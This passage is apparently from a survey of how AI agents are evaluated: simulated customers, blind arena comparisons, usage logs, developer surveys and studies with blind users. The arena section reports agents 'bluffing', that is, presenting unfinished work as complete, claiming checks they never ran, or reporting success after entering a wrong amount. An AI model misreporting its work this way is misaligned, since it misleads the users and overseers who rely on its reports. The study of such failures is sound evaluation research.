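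Chance probably accounts for part of the first error. If all success rates were equally likely beforehand, a task that failed all five runs would still succeed about one time in seven on a fresh attempt with the same simulated user. Under that assumption, even a perfect simulator would have a calibration error of about 8.6 points if tasks were sorted by only five runs. Chance would not explain the 21-point overestimate on the moderately difficult tasks, where it should shift the rate by only about three points. Zhou and colleagues reduced the effect of chance by sorting tasks by their average result across all the simulators.

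The choice of simulator also affects the score, so two developers could report different results for the same agent. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks, Seshadri and colleagues measured success rates of 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Sonnet 4.5 may have seen τ-bench in training, so the difference may not come from how it behaves as a customer.

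### Differences between groups of users

In the United States, Seshadri and colleagues compared White participants who said they mostly used Standard American English with Black participants who said they mostly used African American Vernacular English. They recruited about 40 people for most combinations of age group with either dialect or country.

| Group | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
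|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| African American English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated users best matched speakers of Standard American English. Among participants under 35, they were the worst match for speakers of African American English and for Indian participants. If a perfect simulator would have shown an error of about 8.6 points, the 11.7-point error for Standard American English is fairly small, but the 20.3-point error for African American English is not.

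The 11-point difference in success between the two American groups remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The difference was 19 points among people aged 55 and over, though that comparison includes only 22 speakers of African American English. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

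The study paired dialect with race when recruiting participants, so it can't show that wording caused the gap. Both American groups wrote about 12 or 13 words per message. For speakers of African American English, the agent more often took the right kind of action but got the details wrong (39.0% of tasks, compared with 25.2%). The figures don't show whether it misread the messages or received different details.

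Adjusting the simulator reduced its calibration error for some groups and increased it for others. When Seshadri and colleagues told it to use polite phrases sparingly, the error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American English and 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but using Kenyan names and Nairobi increased it for Kenyan participants by 8.6. Neither instruction reduced the error for every group, so a firm with varied customers would need to check the results for each group.

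### Acting out someone else's goal

People in both experiments pursued goals that someone else had written, which can create errors that real customers wouldn't make. For example, a participant who overlooks a line in the instructions can ask for the wrong lamp and fail the task. Some real customers also give wrong or incomplete information, but they usually know which lamp they want. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and held the user alone responsible for 62.2% of the human failures and 40.0% of the simulated ones.

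Role-play also hides some failures. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), which compares simulators with real purchase outcomes, points out that a τ-bench customer can't decline its goal. The participants were also told to complete every request. A real customer might lose patience and call the shop, or decide that the air purifier isn't worth the trouble of returning. Telling a simulator that it may leave doesn't fully solve the problem. The same paper describes work on ConvApparel, Google's collection of 4,146 conversations between people and shopping assistants, in which simulators still differed from people even when told to quit if they became too annoyed.

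All the conversations were in English and were about shopping or flights. Misunderstandings have greater consequences in health care, and the later section on medicine covers an experiment with members of the public.

### Simulated users who inspect finished work

Besides exchanging messages with a multimodal agent, a user may watch it click through a form and interrupt when she notices a wrong date, or open the finished document and dislike the layout. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) came closer to this situation in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They started from 351 sessions in which people, working in 23 languages, had asked agents to make things such as web apps, games and design assets. Six simulators then replayed the users' side with new agents.

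These goals came from people who had pursued them, which is an improvement on role-play. The simulated user in the study's main tests could read text files, file details and summaries of errors, but this is less informative than playing the game and finding that the jump button feels slow. None of the original users saw what the new agents made.

In their main experiment, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested existing measures of realism. They introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as approving broken work, forgetting requirements or favouring one agent, and checked whether the measures gave the faulty versions lower scores. Three earlier sets of measures each caught five or six faults, but none of the three caught the favouritism, even though it changed how the agents ranked.

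They also tested the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index on five of the faults. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the index scored only 0.55 to 0.61, even when every replay in a group had the fault. Simulators that sound like real customers can still accept a web app that doesn't work.

The researchers' measures caught all ten faults, which is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers both chose the faults and designed the measures. One part of their scoring was also flawed. Their standard simulated users talked for longer than real people did, so cutting the conversations short made the simulated users look more realistic, even though they now left before checking the work. One simulator best reproduced the ranking of agents, and a different one behaved most like the original users.

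### What simulated users are still good for

Zhou, Sun and colleagues found the gap between simulated and human customers, but they still consider simulators valuable for fast, repeatable development. Attempting all 165 τ-bench tasks eight times requires 1,320 conversations. Seshadri and colleagues expected their participants to take nine or ten minutes per task, so at that pace testing each version of an agent would take roughly 200 hours of participants' time. Simulated customers would cost about $300 at the 2024 price, and a developer could repeat the test the same evening after fixing a bug.

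Repeated tests with the same simulator can show whether a change made the agent better or worse, as long as the simulator's bias affects both versions about equally. That is plausible for a repair to a refund tool, but much less so when the agents differ in how they handle people. In the earlier example of two expense agents, a simulated employee who gives the amount, date and project code in her first message would make ambiguous requests clear, which favours agent A.

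Developers can make simulated tests more informative by using several models to simulate customers and reporting the range of results, as Seshadri and colleagues recommend. They can also run a smaller sample with people and use it to correct the simulated results, as the section on building an evaluation explains. The human sample is most useful where the two studies found the simulations weakest, so it helps to include people with varied ways of speaking and unedited requests.

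## Blind comparisons on tasks that users bring

In an arena, users bring their own tasks, whereas participants in the τ-bench experiments acted out goals that someone else had written. Two unnamed agents attempt the same task, and the user votes for the better one. Chatbot Arena popularized this method by ranking chatbots on people's votes between pairs of answers, and researchers have since adapted it to agents that operate computers.

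### How an arena works

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) extends OSWorld's software into an arena for computer-use agents. Suppose the employee with the lunch receipt tries it. She chooses Windows or Ubuntu. She can then accept a ready-made desktop, with some applications, files or web pages already open, or set up her own. She uploads the photo and her expenses spreadsheet and types "Add this lunch to my March expenses."

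The platform starts two virtual machines with identical software and files and assigns each to a randomly chosen agent. The agents work at the same time, see only screenshots, and can take at most 50 steps each. An agent can ask the user a question, which OSWorld doesn't allow.

Afterwards, she watches replays of both runs side by side. She picks the better agent or declares a tie, and labels each run correct, partially correct or wrong. The platform doesn't reveal which agents they were until she has finished, so a company's reputation can't sway her vote. Wang and colleagues put the cost at about $1.24 per comparison, more than half of it for running the models.

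### From votes to ratings

Each vote compares only two agents. To combine the votes into a ranking, Wang and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each agent $i$ a strength $\beta_i$, and the probability that a user prefers agent $i$ to agent $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j}}$$

A program then finds the strengths that best fit the recorded votes. Let $y_b$ be 1 if the first agent wins comparison $b$, 0 if it loses and ½ for a tie, and let $P_b$ be the model's probability that the first agent wins. The program maximises

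$$\sum_b \left[\,y_b\log P_b + (1-y_b)\log(1-P_b)\right]$$

Two agents that were never compared directly can still get ratings on the same scale through the opponents they share. The rating model assumes that one number describes an agent on every kind of task, which is a strong simplification for agents with uneven skills.

The last step converts strengths to the Elo scale, familiar from chess:

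$$E_i = 1000 + 400\log_{10}\!\left(e^{\beta_i}\right), \qquad P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(E_i-E_j)/400}}$$

A lead of 400 points means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 had 1167 points, 103 more than OpenAI's Operator at 1064, which gives Claude Sonnet 4 a 64% probability of winning a comparison between the two.

Claude would score 64% against Operator, with a tie counted as half a win for each side. That score would equal its win rate only if there were no ties. About a third of all votes were ties. If the same share of these two agents' comparisons were ties, Claude would have won about 48% of them and lost 19%, so it would have won about 72% of those with a winner.

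The arena also counts "both bad" votes as ties, so two agents that fail at everything can have the same rating, just as two excellent ones can. A rating shows how an agent compares with others but not whether it is good enough to use.

### Results for twelve agents

Wang and colleagues collected 3,418 votes and kept 2,201 after removing duplicates, off-topic requests, faulty runs and very weak agents. The votes came from 1,058 people, of whom 821 were paid participants from Prolific. An appendix lists only 682 votes from 481 people for the paid participants, so the exact mix of voters is uncertain. The twelve agents date from 2024 and 2025, so their ranks are now mainly of historical interest.

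Users judged only about half of the best agents' runs correct (52.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4). The lowest rates were 8.6% for GPT-4.1 and 11.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

To check the labels, three annotators independently rated 100 runs. Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.78 for correctness, 0.72 for preference and 0.68 for safety. This is fairly good agreement among outside raters, but they might still disagree with the person who wrote the task.

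### Did the rankings reverse?

Wang and colleagues report "striking ranking reversals relative to static benchmarks", but their comparison with OSWorld covers only five of the twelve agents, and only four of those five have ranks on both web benchmarks. In their chart of these ranks, Operator is ahead of ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5, but on their leaderboard it is behind. The table below follows the leaderboard.

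| Agent | Arena rating | Judged correct | Arena rank of the five | OSWorld | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 52.0% | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 52.3% | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 49.9% | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Operator | 1064 | 37.4% | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1023 | 35.8% | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and UI-TARS-1.5 are the only pair, out of ten among the five agents, that changes order between OSWorld and the arena. The web benchmarks differ more from the arena. Four of the five agents can be compared there, and of their six pairs, three change order on WebVoyager and two on Online-Mind2Web, mostly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from third to first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks last in the arena and on all three benchmarks.

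Chance could explain some of these changes. In *CoArena*, Kovuru and Jannu (2026) show that if two agents meet $n$ times without ties, the 95% interval for the gap between them extends at least $681/\sqrt{n}$ points each way. Narrowing the interval to 30 points each way takes about 515 votes on the same pair. Twelve agents form 66 pairs, so 2,201 votes average 33 per pair. Wang and colleagues claim that they could reliably detect a 50-point gap, but this assumes more than 200 votes per pair.

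The Bradley–Terry model does better than this because it also learns from shared opponents. As a rough guide, an agent's total votes can stand in for $n$, which gives about ±30 points for agents with 500 votes and ±65 for those with 110. Ties narrow these ranges by up to a fifth. The 48-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and UI-TARS-1.5 is probably real, but the 28-point gap between UI-TARS-1.5 and Operator could easily be chance. The 27-point gap between the top two agents could easily be chance too, although Wang and colleagues say that the two agents' intervals don't overlap.

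A better example of a reversal is CoAct-1, which can write code and call tools as well as click. Its developers reported 60.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a leading score at the time. In the arena, it came fifth of twelve, and users judged 41.8% of its runs correct. It had only 110 votes, but it trailed Claude Sonnet 4 by 124 points, a larger gap than chance would explain.

### Different tasks or different judges

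A different mix of tasks can by itself change how agents rank, as with the two expense agents earlier. The arena's tasks differ from OSWorld's. Requests averaged about 17 words and were more often open-ended than OSWorld's, and 42% asked the agent to find information. Wang and colleagues used a language model to compare 1,000 of the requests with OSWorld's tasks, and it classified only 207 as similar.

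Claude 3.7 Sonnet led on both the similar and the dissimilar tasks, while UI-TARS-1.5 did relatively better on the similar ones. A difference in tasks would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak. The analysis has 207 comparisons between pairs of seven agents, so each agent appears in about 59, which gives an interval of roughly ±70 points even with ties.

CoAct-1's results also suggest that the type of task affected performance. The agent was competitive on technical work such as debugging but often chose the wrong tool for general requests.

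Voters could also judge agents by different criteria than scripts do. Users marked Operator's runs correct 12.5 percentage points less often than UI-TARS-1.5's, yet Operator was only 28 rating points behind, so users seem to have liked something about it besides correctness. The other four agents in the table rank in nearly the same order by votes as by correctness labels. But the same users supplied both, and those who like an agent may be more generous in marking its runs correct. A cleaner test would be to grade the arena's runs with scripts or have voters judge runs on OSWorld's tasks.

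Harnesses may also have contributed. General-purpose models such as GPT-5, which came eighth, ran in a standard harness that Wang and colleagues supplied, and the earlier macOS results showed how much changing the harness can affect a score.

### What voters preferred

Correctness predicted votes better than anything else Wang and colleagues measured, and speed hardly mattered. When a user marked both runs correct, the winning run was on average only about one step and two seconds shorter than the losing one.

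Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. This fits the earlier argument that a benchmark should give credit for a sensible question. But Claude Sonnet 4 and Operator, which were notably good at asking questions, also rank fairly high overall, so the pattern may partly reflect other strengths of the agents that asked. Comparing the same agent with and without the ability to ask would show whether the questions themselves help.

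Voters disliked agents that repeated an action without effect, and preferred agents that reflected on their mistakes. The measure of reflection is crude, since it counts words such as "retry" and "mistake" in the agent's written reasoning. Wang and colleagues also read 100 comparisons closely and found that users sometimes chose an agent that hadn't finished the task, if it had understood the request and made good progress.

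A script that checks only the final file would miss some of what users ask for. In one comparison, a user asked the agent to encrypt a contract with a password and then reopen the file to make sure it worked. Most graders would pass a correctly encrypted file whether or not the agent had reopened it.

### Human and model judges

Language models could judge far more comparisons than people can, which would be useful if their judgments matched people's. Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *BrowserArena*, tested whether they do, using an arena on live websites. They paid 98 people to submit tasks and vote, and kept 109 comparisons among five models. DeepSeek-R1, the only model that couldn't see screenshots, ranked first. But the ranking is unreliable, because each model took part in only about 44 comparisons, which gives its score an interval of roughly ±100 points.

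Their test of the judges is more useful. For 25 of the tasks, they showed the same pairs of runs to new participants and two models, then compared the answers with the original user's vote.

| Judge | Agreement with the original user |
|---|---|
| Majority of new participants | 63.2% |
| GPT-4o | 68% |
| o4-mini | 58% |
| Majority of new participants, without ties | 100% |

With ties included, GPT-4o agreed with the user slightly more often than other people did, although Anupam and colleagues conclude that there is a sizable gap between models and people. The percentages fit 19 tasks (12, 13 and 11 matches) better than 25, and with 19 tasks GPT-4o's lead over the participants would be a single task. With ties excluded, people matched the user every time, but Anupam and colleagues don't give that figure for the models.

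GPT-4o agreed with the user 79% of the time when it had only the text log, 68% when it also had an animation of the screen, and 48% when it had only the animation. Later models may use images better, since newer models in the earlier audit of failed runs caught more grading mistakes when they had screenshots.

Three studies report closer agreement between model judges and people on a different task, deciding whether a run meets a checklist. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a model judge agreed with people on 89% of 128 phone-agent runs, and on individual criteria it was too lenient about as often as it was too strict. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports agreement on 75 of 80 computer-use tasks, and in all five disagreements the judge marked a task as failed that people had passed. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests phone agents on personalised tasks, agreement was 97% on 100 runs.

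A checklist doesn't help a judge if the evidence is off screen, as when a terminal shows only the last few lines of its output. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a model judge matched people's verdicts on 95 of 120 tasks, while a programmed checker that inspected the software directly matched them on 113. Runs can also last hundreds of steps, and Dong points out in *OSWorld-Pro* that a judge who assesses the process has to work out what each step was for.

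These results support using models to check requirements that someone has written down. An arena user often has no such list and may only discover what she wants when she sees two attempts. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) describes another approach. The company, which runs public rankings of AI models, added rankings in July 2026 that are produced by models trained on millions of its users' votes. Such a model may predict a typical voter's choices well, but it will probably also learn to overlook the same things voters do.

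### Continuous evaluation

*Computer Agent Arena* is a study with a fixed set of votes. Kovuru and Jannu, who work for the company that runs CoArena, describe how an arena could run continuously instead. Their numbers are illustrative, so their paper offers no evidence about any agent.

In this design, users submit tasks continuously, and both agents start within minutes of each submission. The leaderboard updates promptly after each vote. Because the user has just written the task, it can't be in either model's training data unless it resembles an older task. The platform soon turns failed runs into environments where developers can train their agents.

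Using failures as training material could weaken the protection against contamination, because developers can train models on last month's failures before users submit similar tasks this month. The design screens for near-copies of earlier tasks, but it can't exclude new tasks of a kind the models may have been trained on.

It also discards the submitter's vote whenever someone else has judged the same comparison. This guards against a few active users dominating the results, which Kovuru and Jannu expect to be a problem in a new arena. But only the submitter knows what she meant by "my usual coffee", so the rule loses some of the benefit of having users bring their own tasks.

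Scores from a continuous evaluation can also change because the scoring rules change. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that many models moved on its live agent leaderboard after Arena redefined a measure of command-line reliability.

### What the votes leave out

The paid voters in *Computer Agent Arena* had all used chatbots before. They earned £6 an hour. At that rate, the 50 cents that Wang and colleagues budget per comparison covers only about four minutes, whereas the virtual machines ran for about 15. People paid to think of a task may also choose one that is easy to describe and judge. Voters who didn't set up their own desktop got a ready-made one at random, and those who saw a spreadsheet already open were probably more likely to think of a spreadsheet task.

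These users also had little at stake. If an agent ruins a file on a temporary machine, the user can give the agent a low rating and move on. She might judge the same agent very differently if it had overwritten her only copy of a file.

Wang and colleagues also removed tasks that needed an online account, a payment or a change to the system. Their comparison could include the employee's request to update an uploaded spreadsheet, but it would exclude her original request, "File this as an expense," because that requires a login to her employer's site. Anupam and colleagues told participants not to submit questions that a search page or a chatbot could answer, so their tasks aren't a sample of everyday requests either.

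Some errors don't show in a replay. Suppose one agent wrongly enters 28.80 for the lunch, reports success and leaves a tidy spreadsheet, while the other says it can't read the amount and stops. A voter who doesn't check the receipt will probably prefer the first. The new voters in *BrowserArena* took an average of 57 seconds to choose between two runs, which leaves little time for checking.

Agents sometimes present unfinished work as complete. Arena, which ranks agents by signals from live sessions rather than paired votes, calls this "bluffing" and says it is rarer but more consequential than leaving work visibly unfinished. Arena (2026) later compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions and found that even leading models sometimes claimed to have run checks that they hadn't.

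In *BrowserArena*, DeepSeek-R1 never noticed the privacy banner covering part of the page on 80 tasks involving the BBC's website, yet it marked tasks complete more often than any other model. Anupam and colleagues call this misleading. This case is less certain, though, because the model worked from a text list of the page's elements and may have been able to read the headlines anyway. In addition, o4-mini, which judged these runs, had agreed with users only 58% of the time.

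Kovuru and Jannu propose testing voters with comparisons whose right answer is known. This would identify careless voters, but an attentive voter can still miss a wrong amount if the replay never shows the receipt.

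## Field studies, usage logs and surveys

People who use agents for their own jobs and errands bear the consequences when an agent fails, unlike arena voters. Researchers have studied them in three ways. Usage logs, which a product records automatically, cover by far the most people, but the largest published studies are mostly about text-based coding agents. Surveys and interviews collect what people remember and are willing to say. Diaries and direct observation provide most of the evidence about images and video, usually from 20 people or fewer.

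### What usage logs record

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending an email) and sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The tool calls are a random sample of 998,481 from the interface that other businesses use to build agents on Claude. They come from thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably link the calls that belong to the same job. It can follow the Claude Code sessions from start to finish.

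To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude read the sessions instead of reading them themselves. Claude estimated, for example, how risky an action was and whether a person was involved, and grouped similar actions. Anthropic then excluded groups that came from too few calls or customers. These safeguards hide unusual uses and prevent the researchers from checking Claude's labels against most of the original data. When they checked data they could read, they found that Claude had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

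In Claude Code, a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* attributes the long runs to "top users", but the percentile was calculated across turns rather than users.

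Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. As the company acknowledges, METR measures how long a person would need, while the logs show how long Claude ran. An agent might finish in 40 minutes a task that takes a person five hours, so short turns are weak evidence of unused ability. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff, although a developer's employees aren't typical users. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

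### Approving more and interrupting more

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic suggests that they had changed how they supervised the agent. Someone who approves everything in advance has to step in while the agent is working to stop a bad action, instead of refusing it when asked for approval.

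These figures may overstate how much individual users changed. The accounts in this comparison all opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users probably differed from typical newcomers from the start, and many people who disliked the product would have left before reaching 750 sessions. Following the same accounts over time would show how much people changed.

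Anthropic uses the finding to argue against rules requiring a person to approve every action, saying they would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. That may be right, but the company sells the agent, and the logs don't show how many harmful actions users prevented by interrupting or how many they missed.

In the logs, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of the cases where Claude stopped itself, it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches. When people interrupted, the most common reason (32%) was to provide missing technical context or a correction. OSWorld gives no credit for asking, so it does not measure this part of an agent's work.

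About 8,000 of the sampled tool calls (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible. The true number is uncertain because Claude often failed to distinguish real work from tests. Several of the riskiest groups looked like security evaluations, and Anthropic couldn't determine whether financial trades had gone through.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, but sampling individual calls gives more weight to long jobs. A coding job with 300 calls would count thirty times as much as a restaurant booking with ten. The mix also depends on the product. Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues of usage data from Perplexity, the maker of an AI search engine and a web browser with a built-in agent. They found that productivity and learning tasks dominated.

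### Whether the work succeeded

In June 2026, Anthropic published *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, which also attempts to measure success. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and judged whether the person had achieved the goal. For "verified success", the transcript also had to contain at least one hard sign of it, such as a passed test, saved code that matched the request, or the user saying that it had worked.

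Claude also rated each user's expertise in the task. The comparison below adjusts for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user had a software-related job.

| Outcome | Users rated novice | Users rated intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
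| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

The agent's success rate with experienced users could therefore be about 30% or over 90%, depending on how success is defined. Users may have got what they wanted from sessions without a passed test, and may have had no use for code that passed. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see what happened to the work afterwards.

The link between expertise and success is also hard to interpret, because Claude judged both from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. If Claude misunderstands a request and misleads the user, she may look like a novice in a session that would have failed regardless of her expertise. A separate measure of expertise, such as a short test before the session, would avoid this problem.

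"Abandoned" means that Claude judged the session a failure and nobody had written any code. The logs don't show whether the person tried again the next day, asked a colleague or stopped using agents.

### What people who build agents report

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) collected 306 survey responses from developers about their systems and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover 86 systems in production or pilot use. Respondents could skip questions, so many of the percentages are based on far fewer than 86 answers.

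Of the 60 systems whose developers answered a question about autonomy, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task on OSWorld 2.0. Steps and tool calls aren't identical units, but the difference is large. Much of this restraint is deliberate. Six of the interviewed teams let their agents read data but not change anything. One agent diagnoses faults in a company's computer systems, writes a report and proposes a plan, then leaves the repair to an engineer. A firm that wants such an agent learns little from a score for long, unattended runs. It needs to know how well the agent and the engineer perform together, including how often the engineer approves a bad plan.

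Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams evaluated their agents without a benchmark. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a system and compare the results. According to the paper's abstract, 74% of deployed agents "depend primarily on human evaluation", but this overstates the survey result. Only 31 respondents answered the question, and they could choose several methods. Twenty-three of them (74%) used human evaluation, but the survey result doesn't show whether it was their main method. Sixteen used a language model as a judge, and 13 used fixed rules.

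When the teams interviewed used model judges, the judge gave each answer a confidence score, and experts reviewed the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the rest. Automatic checks are difficult in much of this work because errors can take a long time to appear. For example, a mistake by an agent that handles insurance claims might only show up later as a financial loss or a delay in approving a patient's treatment.

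Multimodal agents are much less common than text-based ones. Of 29 respondents, 93% said that their agents accepted text, while far fewer supported images, video or scientific data. Developers most often planned to add those kinds of input next. Interviewed teams said they had started with text because it was easier to measure, check and debug. Pan and colleagues report that teams often put off adding images or video until the text version is reliable. One reason there are so few multimodal agents in use to study, then, is that they are hard to evaluate.

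Pan and colleagues relied on developers' accounts of their systems and didn't inspect the systems themselves. They recruited largely through their professional networks and events linked to Berkeley. Among developers who had evaluated an alternative to their agent, 83% preferred the agent. But a team that tried an agent and went back to its old software wouldn't have a deployed agent to report, so the figure is weak evidence of how often agents are the better choice.

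### Photographs taken by blind people

Blind people have practical reasons to ask an AI system about a photograph, and their questions differ from those in ordinary test sets. For *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) built a dataset from an app that let blind people take a picture and record a spoken question about it. Over four years, 11,045 people asked 72,205 questions. The paper compares this dataset with 14 others, which used existing images or artificial scenes and took their questions from paid workers, research participants or automatic templates.

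The VizWiz photographs were often blurred or badly lit, or showed the wrong thing. One person asked what type of pills she had, but the photo was too poor to tell. Paid workers judged about 28% of the questions unanswerable from the image. By comparison, about 8% of OSWorld's tasks are impossible. A system trained only on clear photographs would have had little practice at recognising when to ask for another.

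VizWiz questions came from real needs, but each was a single question about a single photo, so the app couldn't show what people would ask next or what they would do with the answer.

### A two-week diary study

Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues studied longer exchanges in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026). Twenty blind and low-vision people spent two weeks in late 2024 using VisionPal, an app built with OpenAI's GPT-4o for the study. The app described each photo in one sentence and then answered questions about it. Participants were supposed to fill in a short survey after each use. The researchers collected 551 diary entries, including some without a completed survey, and interviewed every participant.

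People used the app to check whether food was cooked, read menus, find moving boxes and watch a guide dog from a treadmill. The opening descriptions were very accurate, and 91.8% contained no invented details, but the answers to follow-up questions were much worse. The researchers checked these answers against the saved photos, excluding 77 of the 626 questions because the photo didn't contain enough information.

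| VisionPal's response | All 549 answerable questions | 156 questions about text or graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, or incomplete but with nothing false | 63% | 41% |
| Partly or wholly false | 22% | 35% |
| No answer | 15% | 24% |

When VisionPal answered a question, its answer contained false information 26% of the time overall and 46% of the time for questions about text. Some of these errors were hard to notice, such as a wrong cooking time or a dose of 200 mg instead of the 100 mg on the label.

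Participants nevertheless gave one of the two lowest trust ratings in only 26 of 446 completed surveys. Low ratings usually followed errors that participants discovered by acting on an answer or asking a sighted person. For example, one man asked whether his cheese had blue mould, and the app said it didn't, but a friend nearby saw the mould. Without the friend, he might have eaten the cheese and rated the answer highly. A satisfaction survey alone would therefore have missed many of the errors, which Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues could find because they had both the photos and the answers.

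Some features of the study affected how people used the app. The researchers kept the opening descriptions short to encourage questions, so the share of entries with a conversation (68%) may be higher than in commercial apps. VisionPal sent daily reminders, and participants knew that the researchers would see their photos. The researchers also told them not to base critical decisions on the app's answers alone. The error rates are for GPT-4o, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes.

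### Live video

For *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025), Chang, Natalie and colleagues accompanied eight blind or low-vision people as they tried ChatGPT with live video from a phone. The researchers set the tasks, such as choosing the chocolate bar with the most cocoa, finding an umbrella in a room and walking to a sheltered bench. The study was closer to everyday life than a laboratory test with saved images, but participants were not pursuing their own goals.

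ChatGPT did well when the scene was still. It compared cocoa percentages correctly and told one man how to tilt a label to reduce glare. It did badly when people needed descriptions as they moved. When one man asked it to describe what it saw as he turned the camera, it described the first view, offered to continue, and then stayed silent as he panned around the room. Another participant asked "Do you see the umbrella?" 18 times before ChatGPT found it. A test that asked one question about each saved frame would miss this problem, because nobody in it would have to work out when to ask.

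Directions were mostly inaccurate or unclear. ChatGPT told one woman that there was a staircase behind her when there wasn't. The app displayed a warning not to use it for live navigation, but the warning disappeared quickly and screen readers couldn't read it aloud. Chang and colleagues had two researchers accompany each participant to prevent accidents, so the study could reveal dangerous advice but not how often people would follow it when alone.

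Similar studies are also small. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes one in which 13 blind or low-vision people tried an assistant in six set scenarios, and 63 of the 78 attempts (81%) succeeded. In another, four blind people filled in paper forms with an assistant's help. They started writing in the correct field 63.2% of the time but kept the whole answer inside it only 43.6%, so the success rate depends heavily on what counts as filling in a field.

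The choice of participants also affects the results. *I Can See Forever!* (2025) tested live video with eight volunteers, three of whom were sighted people wearing blindfolds. Someone who has just put on a blindfold lacks the skills that blind people use to get around. Several participants in the study by Chang and colleagues combined ChatGPT's descriptions with sounds, touch or a white cane, and a blindfolded volunteer might fail at tasks they completed this way.

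### Agents on a live coffee shop site

*Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying people using a screen-operating agent on a real service. Fourteen participants designed an agent for a popular coffee chain's website. They started with an agent that simply tried to carry out a request and had 30 minutes to improve it, for example by deciding when it should show a plan, ask a question or wait for confirmation. They then ran their designs on the live site, logged in to a real account with payment details attached.

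Because the account was real, the question of when to confirm an order had practical consequences. But the participants were acting as designers rather than as customers who wanted coffee. They controlled a researcher's screen over a video call, so they didn't have to expose their own accounts. This setup also meant that the agent didn't have to learn their usual orders or deal with items already in their carts.

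In an earlier part of the project, 20 people used what they thought was an agent to book holiday rentals or shop online, while a researcher secretly operated it (a Wizard of Oz study). Liang and colleagues could introduce errors, ambiguous requests and risky steps on purpose and ask people how they wanted the agent to respond. The method works well for finding out what users want an agent to do when something goes wrong, but it can't show how often a real agent goes wrong.

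### Who is missing

All these studies can miss people who stopped using an agent. Suppose a firm gives an agent to 100 employees who use it equally often. It succeeds 90% of the time for half of them and 50% of the time for the rest, perhaps because they have messier files, so the overall success rate is 70%. After a month, half of the second group stop using it. The success rate in the firm's logs is now almost 77%, even though the agent hasn't improved for anyone.

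Diary studies can have the same problem at recruitment. Everyone in the VisionPal study had used similar apps before, and Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues describe them all as experts. People who had tried such an app and found it useless were presumably less likely to volunteer. Participants also had to own an iPhone or another Apple mobile device. They submitted between 5 and 62 entries each, so frequent users' questions count more toward the overall error rate.

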